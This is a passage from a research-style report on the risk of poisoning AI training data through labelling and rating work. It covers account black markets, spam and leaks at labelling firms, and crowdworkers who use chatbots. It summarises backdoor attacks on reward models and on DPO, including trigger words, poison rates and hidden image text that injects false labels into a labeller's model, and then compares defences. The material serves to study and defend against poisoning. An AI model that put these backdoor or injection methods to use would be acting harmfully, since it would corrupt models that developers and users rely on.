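Workers can get around a labelling platform's identity checks by using someone else's account. AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, an investigation by two reporters on a 2024–25 fellowship, describes a black market on Facebook and WhatsApp for labellers' accounts. Traders mostly offered accounts on Outlier, which belongs to Scale AI, but also on Prolific and other platforms. Outlier pays more in rich countries, so someone in Kenya or India can earn more by working through a European or American account. Some workers buy the account, and others split the pay with its owner.

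The reporters tested this market in three ways. First, one posed as a resident of Spain and let a trader calling himself Felix start opening an Outlier account under that identity, but stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. Felix claimed to prepare ten false accounts a day for work, and the WhatsApp group where they met had about 1,000 members. The reporters then tried to buy an account for $70, but the seller took $100, demanded another $50 and never handed over the account. Finally, they advertised for someone to work on an Outlier account for 40% of its earnings, and spoke to six interested people in Kenya. One said he managed a team of workers and that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts.

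The figures come from traders who have reason to exaggerate, and the reporters never obtained a working account. But if the trade works as described, it defeats identity, phone and location checks, because a genuine resident passes them and then someone else does the work. The known harm is fraud, and there is no sign of poisoned data.

An attacker could use the same market to get many votes. Forty accounts would make up only about 5% of the crowd of 747 that relabelled CIFAR-10, too few to win many three-way votes if the platform assigned the pictures at random. They would make up 13% of the crowd on a project with 300 people.

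Outlier told AlgorithmWatch that all contributors must pass identity verification before working, and that it investigates accounts flagged by its fraud detection. It didn't directly say whether it could be certain that the people who signed up were the ones doing the tasks. An American student in Germany who worked for Outlier said that the company had begun banning significantly more people.

Stricter checks can also hurt honest workers. Kauffman (2026), in *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, recalls that Mechanical Turk could ban people who shared an internet address, including members of the same family. That check might stop one person from running ten accounts at home, but it doesn't distinguish that person from a household of legitimate workers.

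### Spam on a project for Google

Scale AI's "Bulba Experts" programme was supposed to provide specialists to train Google's AI systems. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarises Inc. magazine's June 2025 investigation of the programme, based on internal documents and interviews with former contractors. Between March 2023 and April 2024, contributors submitted gibberish, false information and text written by chatbots, and many were paid for it.

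A former manager who reviewed contributors' work told Inc. that customers sometimes required contributors to have certain degrees, but nobody verified them. The manager also said that Scale had once put 800 spammers into their team. Some people Scale had removed came back by disguising their location. Supervisors were advised to check submissions with ZeroGPT, a program meant to detect AI-written text. Some memos called for excluding contributors from whole countries, including Kenya and Pakistan. These bans shut out honest workers, but someone with a bought account could get around them.

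A Scale spokesperson said the story was full of inaccuracies and that the company had "clear safeguards in place to detect and remove spam" before delivery. The two sides therefore disagree about how much spam reached Google. By the former workers' account, the spam got past worker selection and sometimes review, and the known harm was poor quality.

Someone planting a backdoor would submit much better work than these spammers. But spam could still help the attacker, because reviewers who are busy with hundreds of people writing nonsense have less time to check work that looks competent.

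Spam also affects small projects. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and language models interpret the word "they", researchers had to disregard 23 of 41 crowdworkers. Because the researchers had paid all 41, 100 usable examples cost $93.33 instead of the nominal $40.98. Local students cost $68.75 per 100 examples. Vetting had failed to keep the bad workers out, but later checks caught at least these 23.

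### Leaked instructions

In 2025, Business Insider found confidential material from Scale AI's customers in publicly accessible documents. According to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, the material included at least seven instruction manuals for Google, which described weaknesses in its chatbot Bard and how contractors should address them. Some manuals still carried Google's branding, although Scale was supposed to keep the customer anonymous. Other files described at least ten projects for xAI, including one with 700 prompts for improving conversation. Scale had also exposed sensitive information about thousands of its own contractors. Google and xAI declined to comment, and Meta didn't respond.

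The leak let unauthorised people read Scale's documents and identify its customers. That exposure is the known harm, but an attacker could also have used the files to choose a target and learn what acceptable work looked like before joining the project.

Contractors can also leak material deliberately. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, Cox (2026) used internal documents and real prompts to show that people were reading ChatGPT users' conversations to improve OpenAI's models. Cox later obtained documents from other OpenAI projects, which could involve more than ten thousand contractors. One document, now partly public, includes a rule that reviewers must not explain why they suspect somebody of using AI, because people who know what reviewers look for can hide their AI use more easily. These leaks went to a journalist, and there is no sign that an attacker used them.

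### The intrusion at Mercor

In March 2026, a hacking group called TeamPCP hid malicious code in LiteLLM, a free software library that connects programs to AI services. The code was designed to steal login credentials. Security staff found and removed it within hours, but developers typically download LiteLLM millions of times a day. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected.

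Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have taken up to four terabytes of Mercor's data, including source code and database records. It published samples that appeared to include internal messages and videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems. Mercor confirmed the security incident but didn't answer Nolan's questions about the gang's claims. It said it had moved promptly to contain the problem and that outside investigators were examining it.

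Meta suspended its work with Mercor after a data breach, and OpenAI and Anthropic began investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). One class action covered more than 40,000 people. By late April, Mercor faced at least seven such lawsuits, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information* (2026). The exposed material allegedly included facial biometrics and screenshots of workers' computers, so monitoring meant to keep labellers honest may have given the intruders more to steal. In a statement cited by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, Mercor "strongly" disputed the lawsuits' "speculative claims".

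The intruders got in through software that Mercor trusted, so approval rates, gold questions and voting were irrelevant. The known harm is leaked data. None of these accounts mentions altered labels, but they don't establish whether the stolen credentials would have let someone alter labels. Reading a database and changing it often require different permissions. An intruder with both permissions would be close to the attacker assumed in the strongest label-only experiments.

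### Labellers who use language models

Labellers can also hand their work to an AI model. The most widely quoted figure comes from *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, by Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023). Around 1 June 2023, they paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 each to summarise medical research abstracts in about 100 words, and received 46 distinct summaries from 44 people.

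To estimate how many of the 46 summaries came from a language model, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries people had written before ChatGPT and on others generated with ChatGPT. It was at least 97% accurate in tests on similar material. The classifier rated 21 of the 46 summaries (46%) as more likely than not to be AI-written, including 15 (33%) that it rated at least 98% likely.

The researchers also recorded what workers typed and pasted. Five summaries involved no pasting, and the stricter version of the classifier marked all five as human. Of the 13 pasted summaries that shared little text with the original abstract, it marked 10 as AI-written. Both results suggest that the classifier worked, though the samples were very small.

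The range of 33% to 46% comes from applying two cut-offs to the same 46 summaries. With so few summaries, the statistical uncertainty runs from 20% to 61%. The researchers also chose a task that is tedious for people and easy for a chatbot. The Next Web's figure for Mechanical Turk workers comes from this one writing task, so it can't show how many used AI to label photographs.

A month later, a larger study found about the same rate on Prolific. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) estimated that 33–35% of 168 summaries were AI-written. In a follow-up with 720 people, the estimate was 27.6% when workers faced no restrictions. It fell to 15.9% when the researchers told workers not to use AI and showed them the text as an image, which made it harder to copy. Self-reports missed much of the problem, since only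 11 of 31 workers with especially clear signs of AI use admitted it.

Newer studies found very different rates of AI use depending on the platform and the method of measurement. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) gave 250 people one of five versions of a survey about drones in July and August 2025. They counted anyone who seemed, from signs such as pasted text, to have used AI for at least one written answer. The rate ranged from under 10% on Prolific to over 80% on Mechanical Turk, even though every participant had an approval rate above 98%. Asking Prolific workers not to use AI brought the detected rate there to zero. Blocking copy and paste on Mechanical Turk made the answers worse.

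The 80% figure comes from about 50 people per version on a platform that has since closed, and the researchers could not confirm who had used AI. The lower rate on Prolific doesn't mean AI use there has fallen since 2023, because answering a five-minute survey is easier than summarising medical research.

Detection of AI-written answers is unreliable enough to change the estimates. In *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys*, Zhang, Katoh and Pei (2025) asked four language models to identify such answers in seven surveys. Four of the surveys were from 2021, before ChatGPT, so any answers flagged in them were presumably false alarms.

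| Model used as detector | Flagged in 2021 surveys | Flagged in 2023–24 surveys | Estimated AI use after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 6.2% | 30.6% | 26% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 9.9% | 38.6% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 41.2% | 55.9% | 25% |
| GPT-4 | 42.3% | 53.7% | 20% |

The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that the false alarm rate stayed the same and that the detectors caught every AI-written answer. If they missed some, the true rates would be higher. The correction brings the four estimates much closer together, but a detector that flags two in five human answers is useless for deciding whom to dismiss.

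Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowdworkers, 44 had seen signs of AI use. The rate was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, who had had more chances to see it. Nine of the 155 admitted to using AI to fill in parts of the survey.

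The newer labelling firms dismiss people for using language models to do their work. One contractor told Cox that in a group of thousands "there are tons that have been caught". But under the rules in an internal document, reviewers could not use AI detectors, because the detectors are unreliable, and had to judge the overall pattern of someone's work instead. Mercor said that its contracts prohibit using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone confirmed to have done so.

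Labellers who use AI can pass checks meant to show that a person did the work carefully. Xu and Malkin note that language models can answer typical attention checks, arguably better than people. In the Prolific study, AI-written summaries kept more of the essential keywords than human ones. The known harms are a loss of independent human judgement and sometimes poor quality, but none of these studies found deliberate poisoning.

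### One model behind several votes

Majority voting relies on labellers making different mistakes, but labellers who copy answers from the same model will share its mistakes. In the Prolific study, AI-written summaries scored 45.6% on a measure of similarity, compared with 27.1% for human-written ones. In Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, 14 of the 44 researchers who had seen AI use said they had noticed it because different workers gave very similar answers. None of these studies tested whether labellers who use AI would also choose the same wrong class for a photograph, and similar wording doesn't prove that they would.

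Suppose three labellers choose between two classes, and each is right 90% of the time when working alone. Some of them instead copy a model that is also right 90% of the time and gives everyone the same answer.

| Share of labellers who copy the model | Majority wrong, all photographs | Majority wrong, photographs the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| One third | 4.7% | 35% |
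| 80% | 9.3% | 91% |
| All | 10% | 100% |

If all three labellers copy the model, the customer pays for three independent answers but gets only the model's. A more accurate model would make the copying harder to detect. If it were right 99% of the time, labellers who copied it would get only 1% of labels wrong, and would score better on gold questions than three people working independently. Aggregation methods that reward agreement could also give the copied answers extra weight.

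An attacker could exploit this by supplying photographs that contain text instructing the model to give a false label. If the model followed the instruction, the last column of the table would apply. About 35% of such photographs would get the false label if a third of labellers copied it, and about 91% would if 80% did. A supplier could then mount a dirty-label attack without controlling any labellers, although anyone who looked at the photograph might notice the text. Zeeshan and Satti's experiments on finished models suggest that the text could be hidden, because their instructions appeared only after the picture was reduced in size.

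No published experiment described here has tested whether text added to a labelling task can change a model's answer. Xu and Malkin give some indirect support for the idea, since they recommend that researchers add instructions and questions aimed at AI to detect its use. If text in a task can make a model's output show that it came from AI, other text might change the model's answer. But the browser agents they tested, which are AI systems that can fill in web forms on their own, often identified themselves as AI and refused surveys not intended for them. Labellers may also use different models, some of which might not be affected by the text.

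Labellers probably use chatbots less for photographs than for writing. Choosing between "truck" and "deer" takes a few seconds, so pasting each picture into a chatbot would slow a labeller down. A browser agent would remove that obstacle. Xu and Malkin found no participants using one in the summer of 2025, before such agents were widely available.

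## Can people who rate chatbot answers plant a backdoor?

Labelling firms now sell comparisons between chatbot answers, along with answers that people have written. In experiments on small language models, researchers planted backdoors by altering about 1% of such comparisons. In most of those experiments, though, the attacker also controlled part of the prompt, the text the chatbot replies to.

A rater who both writes prompts and chooses between answers can carry out a dirty-label attack alone, by putting a trigger in a prompt and then choosing the wrong answer. Someone who labels photographs can choose the wrong label but can't add the trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2023) note in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* that the same person wrote each prompt and chose between the two answers in a collection of comparisons that Anthropic published in 2022. Most of the experiments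 below reuse that collection.

### From ratings to behaviour

A company usually begins with written answers and trains a language model to imitate them, a step called supervised fine-tuning. It then shows raters two answers to the same prompt and asks which is better. From their choices it trains a reward model, a second model that gives any answer a score *r*. The training assumes that a rater prefers answer *A* to answer *B* with probability

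*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(*r*(*B*) − *r*(*A*))).

The probability is 50% if the scores are equal, 73% if *A* scores one point higher, and 95% if *A* scores three points higher. Training adjusts the scores to fit the raters' choices as well as possible.

Finally, the chatbot writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as PPO makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the chatbot drifts from its starting behaviour. Nobody rates the new answers by hand, so a hostile rater can influence this stage only through the reward model.

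Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, leaves out the reward model. It uses the same formula but sets

*r*(*A*) = *β* log(*π*(*A*) / *π*₀(*A*)),

where *π*(*A*) is the probability that the chatbot now gives to the answer, *π*₀(*A*) is the probability it gave before this step, and *β* controls how far the chatbot can move. The raters' choices then change the chatbot directly.

### Poisoning the reward model

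Rando and Tramèr added a trigger word to some prompts in Anthropic's collection and marked the more harmful answer to each as the preferred one. They altered 212 comparisons, or 0.5%, and trained a reward model based on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2. When the trigger was present, the reward model scored the safer answer higher in 42.5% of test pairs, compared with 73.3% for a model trained on the unaltered data. Its accuracy on pairs without the trigger didn't fall.

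The chatbot was much harder to poison. In both the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions, the backdoor appeared only when Rando and Tramèr altered 5% of the comparisons, or more than 2,100. For the smaller chatbot, 3% was enough if they trained it for twice as long or poisoned only prompts about one harmful topic. They suggest that this kind of training tolerates some poison because it already has to tolerate disagreement among honest raters, but they didn't test that explanation. They also used the same prompts, including the triggers, for the reward model and the chatbot. A company that used new prompts for the chatbot would probably be harder to attack.

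Poisoned written answers can make up for a weak attack on the reward model. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues tested Llama-3 8B and three sizes of Qwen3 in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026). On its own, altering 5% of the comparisons had almost no effect on the final chatbot. When they also poisoned 2% of the written examples of refusing harmful requests, about 90 answers, the backdoor worked on the larger models but not the smallest. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned the written answers in their main experiments, which may help explain why 5% was enough for them. They say their attack also works when those answers are clean, so the two papers don't fully agree.

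### Training directly on preferences

Attacks on DPO often need less poisoned data, especially if the attacker chooses the comparisons carefully. In *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024), Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues trained a clean copy of the model and found the comparisons where it most strongly favoured the raters' choice. They then added a trigger to those prompts and reversed the choices. On Llama 2 7B, poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons this way did about as much harm as poisoning 4% at random.

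That attacker needs access to the customer's model or a similar one. The most influential comparisons for Llama 2 hardly overlapped with those for the other two models in the study. The reversed choices are also probably the easiest for a second rater to catch, because the better answer should be fairly obvious.

How often such an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) tried to make 22 models mention a chosen company, politician or political topic whenever a prompt ended with a certain ordinary question. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen-2.5 family, the attack succeeded 31% of the time on the model with 7 billion parameters, 78% on the one with 14 billion and 54% on the one with 32 billion.

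The trigger can be a tone of voice instead of a fixed phrase. In *GREAT*, Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025) used angry language as the trigger, so that a chatbot would help with a violent request if the user sounded furious. The backdoor also responded to angry sentences that weren't in the training data. But the poisoned Llama model also gave harmful answers to about 24% of normal inputs, so the backdoor doesn't account for all the harmful answers.

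Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026) had much less success in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, where they tried to make chatbots express a negative opinion of AI whenever the subject came up. After training, both of their models gave the poisoned answer a higher probability than its alternative in over 98% of the poisoned pairs, but the models seldom wrote such answers to new prompts. DPO trains a model to make one answer more likely relative to another, and both can remain unlikely.

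| Study | Model | Comparisons poisoned | Result with the trigger present | What the attacker controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pathmanathan and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | 0.5%, chosen using the model | Harmfulness of 3.4 out of 5, against 2.3 with random selection | Trigger in the prompt; choice |
| Dutta and colleagues | Llama-3.1 8B | 1% | 71.7% of answers harmful | Trigger in the prompt; choice |
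| Sanderson and colleagues | Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 92.8% of answers harmful | Trigger in the prompt; choice |
| Fu and colleagues | 22 models | 3% | Mentions rose by 0.7 to 82 percentage points, depending on the model | Trigger in the prompt; preferred answer |
| Wu and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B; Qwen2.5 7B | 10% | 30% and 7% of answers negative about AI | Prompt; both answers |

### Raters who can't write the prompts

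A rater who only chooses between answers can still use something that already occurs in the prompts as a trigger, much as an image labeller could use a pencil on a table. *RLHFPoison* (2023) describes an attack triggered by a common question word. The attacker reverses choices where the rejected answer was longer, to teach the chatbot to write longer answers when the word appears. Longer answers do little harm, and none of the studies described here produced a backdoor for dangerous answers through reversed choices alone.

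Making a chatbot generally harmful, without a trigger, takes far more false ratings. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to reverse about 25% of the comparisons, even when they chose the most influential ones. An attacker might do better by calculating which comparisons to reverse together, as FLIP does for images. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) calculates how reversing each comparison would change the training gradient, then searches for a set that produces the change the attacker wants. One of its search methods was so slow that the researchers tried it on only 50 comparisons from a real dataset.

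People who supply the answers have more freedom than people who only rate them. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added comparisons equal to 1–5% of the original data, with answers that praised or criticised a chosen company or group. The reward model then favoured such answers over the original preferred ones 80–95% of the time. The attack used no trigger, so the chatbot could bring up the chosen name in reply to any prompt.

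Ordinary users can also gain some control over a chatbot's answers by rating them. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who asks a chatbot to pick at random between a true statement and a false one, and gives a thumbs-up whenever it picks the false one. They trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 pieces of feedback, 200 of them hostile. In multiple-choice tests, the model then chose false statements about an invented animal up to 65% of the time, compared with 5% before. The false facts didn't appear in its open-ended answers. When 5,000 of 10,000 examples were hostile, they did, but in only 16% of answers. Insecure programming habits were easier to teach. After 200 hostile examples, the model used one in 60% of its open-ended solutions.

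### Honest raters often disagree

People can reasonably prefer different answers to the same question, whereas a photograph of a truck has a correct label. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.50 on law and regulation and 0.35 on the arts.

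Other studies found similar rates. Repeated human ratings for *Aya Model* (2024), a multilingual chatbot project, agreed 67.4% of the time on average, ranging from 57% for Serbian to 77% for Russian. In *TaP* (2025), people agreed with each other nearly 80% of the time, and language models agreed with each other more than 90% of the time.

Raters don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same answer in 68% of them. They were more consistent when they had first called an answer "much better" (74%) than when they had called it "slightly better" (59%).

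This much disagreement makes it hard to spot a rater who lies selectively. If honest raters agree with each other 71.4% of the time, an otherwise honest rater who reverses 2% of their choices will agree with the others about 70.5% of the time. Even after 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the customer couldn't tell the difference.

Disagreement also weakens majority voting. If each comparison has a better answer and each rater picks it 83% of the time, two raters would agree about 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17² ≈ 0.72), close to the 71.4% agreement rate. A lone liar in a group of three would then win the vote about 31% of the time, compared with 19% if the two honest raters were each right 90% of the time.

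Honest raters may agree more about whether an answer is dangerous than about which research report is better. If so, these figures overstate how well a dishonest rater could hide an attack on safety. But Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model matched the raters' choices on only 73% of safety comparisons, so some of those choices must be hard to predict too.

Gold questions are harder to write for the same reason, and customers may have to use pairs where one answer is obviously better. *HREF* (2024), a project that rated answers to instructions, required Prolific workers to have a degree and a 99% approval rate, and to choose correctly on at least nine of ten easily distinguishable pairs. Someone choosing at random would pass this test about 1% of the time, but a capable attacker should pass easily.

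### Reasons to expect a lower risk

Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold suggests that training through a reward model can dilute small amounts of poison. Later training on clean data can also undo an attack. When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned up to 4% of the written refusals and then ran DPO on clean comparisons, the backdoor stopped working. But it worked every time when they poisoned 0.5% of the refusals (about 23 answers) and 1% of the comparisons. So if a customer buys both the refusals and the comparisons from one firm, training on the comparisons may not remove a backdoor planted in the refusals.

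Adding more honest feedback may not help much. Hillel and colleagues mixed 100 hostile examples about false financial news with 10,000 ordinary ones, and the model still chose the false claim 73% of the time in multiple-choice tests, up from 34% before the attack. They conclude that the number of hostile examples matters more than their share. If that also holds for backdoors, a large project would be little safer than a small one.

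Poisoning even a small share of the data can take several attackers. On a project with 300 raters who do equal amounts of work, three would have to poison everything they rated to reach 1%, and fifteen to reach 5%. Thirty raters could reach 1% by each poisoning a tenth of their work, which would be less conspicuous but would require many more conspirators or a supply of bought accounts.

Such groups should be harder to assemble when firms vet experts, but none of these studies tested this by trying to get hostile raters past a firm's checks. The researchers altered existing data or simulated feedback instead. The largest model in these attacks had 32 billion parameters, and none of the experiments poisoned the training of a leading company's chatbot.

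Researchers have tested some automated checks. Dutta and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to look for their poisoned prompts, and it did better when they gave it more details about the trigger, but a customer normally wouldn't have those details. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested whether three programs that detect unusual text, and a language model acting as a judge, could find poison in written training examples. Most versions of these checks found none of it, because the examples looked like ordinary work on the subject.

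A company can also replace raters with automatic checks, such as testing whether a mathematical answer is correct. This removes false ratings, but *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) shows that an attacker who supplies training prompts can still plant a backdoor.

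## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The most thorough test of defences against false labels is an audit that Dey and Islam published in October 2026. They attacked CIFAR-10 with FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only labels, and then tried to find the false labels before training. They assumed that the customer has the pictures and labels, but no trusted data and no warning of an attack.

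### Why a trained model hides false labels

Many defences train a model on the suspect data and look for pictures with unusual features, which are the numbers a network calculates from a picture before choosing a class. If an attacker labels a dog "cat", training pushes the network to answer "cat" for that picture, partly by making its features more like a cat's. The picture's features then sit among those of real cats, so it doesn't look odd for its label.

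Dey and Islam measured this effect with a check that compares each label with the labels of similar pictures. For picture *i* with label *y*ᵢ, the check finds the *k* pictures with the most similar features, *N*(*i*), and calculates

*d*(*i*) = (1/*k*) Σ 1[*y*ⱼ ≠ *y*ᵢ], summed over the pictures *j* in *N*(*i*).

The term 1[*y*ⱼ ≠ *y*ᵢ] is 1 if a neighbour has a different label and 0 if it has the same one. If 15 of 20 neighbours have a different label, the score is 0.75.

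They ran the same check on features from a ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels and from DINOv2, a public image model trained without labels, which they used without further training. As a control, they also used a ResNet-32 trained on correct labels, which a customer in this position wouldn't have.

The table gives results for an attack that makes models classify dog images containing a trigger as cats. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen false label gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect check gives 1. Average precision is roughly the share of flagged labels that are false, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. Guessing gives about 0.03, because 3% of the labels were false.

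| Source of the features | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-32 trained on the poisoned labels | 0.546 | 0.05 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 0.967 | 0.35 |
| ResNet-32 trained on correct labels (control) | 0.995 | 0.86 |

The control shows that a ResNet-32's features work very well for this check until the network learns the false labels. DINOv2 avoids the problem because it is not trained on the customer's labels. With DINOv2's features, the check's average precision is still only 0.35, so a customer who used it would also flag many correct labels.

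### SPECTRE and the frozen-feature audit

Jha and colleagues, who invented the FLIP attack, recommend a defence called SPECTRE. With 1,000 false labels and the wave trigger, SPECTRE cut FLIP's success rate to 1.3%, while two older defences left it above 96%. Two of FLIP's three inventors had helped to develop SPECTRE, but Dey and Islam later got a similar result.

*SPECTRE* (Hayase, Kong and colleagues, 2021) builds on the idea in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018) that the many clean pictures and few poisoned ones in a class should have different average features. The 2018 method measures differences along the direction in which the features vary most, so it can miss poison that differs in another direction. SPECTRE estimates how the clean features vary, using statistics that a few outliers can't distort much. It then rescales the features so that the clean ones vary equally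 in every direction, which makes the poison stand out. The customer deletes the pictures that stand out most and trains a new model on the rest.

The original SPECTRE method deletes 1.5 times the estimated number of poisoned pictures, but a customer doesn't know that number, so Dey and Islam had it delete 20% of every class.

They compared it with a second check on DINOv2's features, which worked better than counting neighbours. This "prototype" audit averages the features of each class and scores each picture as

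*p*(*i*) = max over *c* of (*f*ᵢ · *μ*꜀) − *f*ᵢ · *μ*(*y*ᵢ),

where *f*ᵢ is the picture's features, *μ*꜀ the average for class *c*, and *μ*(*y*ᵢ) the average for the class on its label. A high score means that another class fits the picture better. Because false labels also distort the averages, the audit drops the fifth of each class that lies furthest from its average and calculates the averages again.

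| Attack and defence | Pictures deleted, of 50,000 | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck to deer, no defence | 0 | 89.5% | 99.7% |
| Truck to deer, SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 90.9% | 1.0% |
| Truck to deer, frozen-feature audit | 2,981 (6%) | 92.2% | 0.2% |
| Dog to cat, no defence | 0 | 89.3% | 94.7% |
| Dog to cat, SPECTRE | 10,000 (20%) | 89.1% | 51.3% |
| Dog to cat, frozen-feature audit | 2,728 (5.5%) | 91.9% | 24.3% |

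If the customer had paid three labellers per picture, SPECTRE's deletions would waste 30,000 paid answers and the audit's deletions would waste about 9,000. To catch 90% of the false labels in the truck-to-deer attack, SPECTRE deleted 8,555 correctly labelled pictures and the audit deleted 69. SPECTRE does much better when given the class the attacker chose, and was then roughly competitive with the audit on dogs and cats. *Backdoor Attacks Against Dataset Distillation* (2023) also found that SPECTRE worked unevenly across datasets, though against a different attack.

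The audit also needs less computing than SPECTRE. Running DINOv2 over the 50,000 pictures took 8% as long as training the customer's model once, while SPECTRE requires training that model twice, once to get the features and again after the deletions. A still simpler check is to delete pictures on which the trained model has a high loss, but catching 90% of the false labels in the truck-to-deer attack this way also meant deleting 14,382 correctly labelled pictures.

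### Where the audit falls short

The audit stopped the truck-to-deer attack almost completely, but the backdoor still worked about 24% of the time on the three harder pairs of classes (dog to cat, cat to dog, and car to truck). By comparison, a clean model mistakes about 6% of dog images containing the trigger for cats.

Dey and Islam suggest predicting which pairs are hard by counting how many pictures of one class a person could relabel as the other without conflicting with the labels of most neighbouring pictures. The count was zero for truck to deer and between 72 and 265 for the harder pairs. Among the harder pairs, the count didn't predict how much of the attack would survive. Another 28 of the 90 possible pairs have a count of zero, but nobody has tested the audit on them.

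An attacker who knows about the audit can choose false labels that get past it. When Dey and Islam simulated this with dogs and cats, the prototype audit found only 1.4% of the false labels, while the simpler neighbour check found 58.5% of them. Avoiding detection also limited the attacker, because labels that score low on the audit aren't necessarily the best ones for planting a backdoor. After the customer deleted the 5% of pictures that the prototype audit ranked as most suspicious, the attack succeeded about 24% of the time, almost the same as when the attacker ignored the audit. But the simulated attacker didn't redesign the attack around the audit, and one who did might succeed more often.

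Detection scores are also a poor guide to protection. On dogs and cats, Confident Learning, a standard method for finding label errors, had a slightly higher AUROC than the prototype audit (0.959 against 0.951). When each method deleted the same number of pictures, the attack succeeded 67.3% of the time after Confident Learning and 25.7% after the audit. AUROC depends on how a method ranks all 50,000 pictures, but the customer deletes only the few thousand ranked highest. The attack success rate after retraining is therefore a better measure for comparing defences.

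All these results come from CIFAR-10, one type of network and essentially one trigger. DINOv2 learned from web pictures that resemble CIFAR-10, so the audit may work much worse on medical scans or satellite images. The audit also checks only whether a label fits its picture, so it can't find a faint trigger on a correctly labelled picture of a deer. It might catch a truck hidden inside a photograph of a deer if the customer runs it on the downscaled picture the model will receive, but nobody seems to have tried this.

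### META-SIFT: finding a small clean set

Many other defences need some clean examples for comparison and can fail if a few of those examples are poisoned. Zeng and colleagues tested a detector that caught 99.95% of poisoned pictures when given 100 clean examples, but only 3.11% when one of the 100 was poisoned. Another defence retrains a backdoored model to forget its trigger. After retraining, the attack still worked 12.6% of the time when all 1,000 examples were clean, and 81.8% of the time when eight were poisoned.

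Picking examples at random is risky because, if 1% of a batch is poisoned, 100 random pictures have only a 37% chance of all being clean (0.99¹⁰⁰). Inspectors from labelling companies missed most of the faint changes, so human inspection doesn't solve this.

META-SIFT looks for a clean set by dividing the data into two parts. If a model trains only on clean pictures, it should do badly on poisoned ones. The method therefore looks for a set *B* that makes the model's loss on everything outside *B* as high as possible:

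choose *B* to maximise Σ *L*(*θ*\*(*B*), *z*), summed over the examples *z* outside *B*,

where *θ*\*(*B*) = the parameters *θ* that minimise Σ *L*(*θ*, *z*), summed over the examples *z* in *B*.

The optimisation has two levels because testing each choice of *B* requires training a model on *B* and then measuring the model's loss on the rest of the data. *B* must also contain the same number of pictures from each class, and it must include most of the dataset because the method assumes that most of the data is clean.

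Trying every possible *B* would take too long, so META-SIFT gives each picture a weight between 0 and 1, which a small network sets according to the picture's loss. It alternates between updating the model and updating this network as it goes through the data. It repeats the process with different random starting points, then scores randomly cropped, rotated and blurred versions of the pictures. It averages the weights and keeps the pictures with the highest averages.

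META-SIFT reportedly selected 1,000 pictures from CIFAR-10 without including a poisoned one under each of 12 attacks, including attacks that change pictures faintly but leave their labels correct. Selection took about 500 seconds, while several competing methods needed more than 5,400 seconds just to train a model first. On traffic signs, the defence that makes a model forget its trigger cut an attack's success rate from 97.4% to 10.7% when it used META-SIFT's selection, slightly better than with a random clean set.

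META-SIFT could reliably pick out only about 5% of a dataset, which is too little to train a good model on, so a customer needs another defence to make use of the selection. Zeng and colleagues tried two ways of disguising poisoned pictures from META-SIFT, and both failed, but they leave open whether a better disguise exists. FLIP appeared after their paper, so they did not test META-SIFT against it. META-SIFT learns from the customer's labels, as SPECTRE does, so FLIP's distortion of the features could interfere with it.

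### LABOR: people name groups of pictures

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Just a little human intelligence feedback!*, combine automatic grouping with a little human checking. Their method, LABOR, has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on the suspect data.
2. Sort the same pictures into groups by appearance, ignoring their labels, with as many groups as there are classes.
3. Have a person look at 5 to 20 pictures in each group and name the group after the class that most of them show.
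4. Delete every picture for which the model's answer differs from the group's name.

A patched truck labelled "deer" should land among the trucks, because the grouping never sees the false label, while the backdoored model answers "deer".

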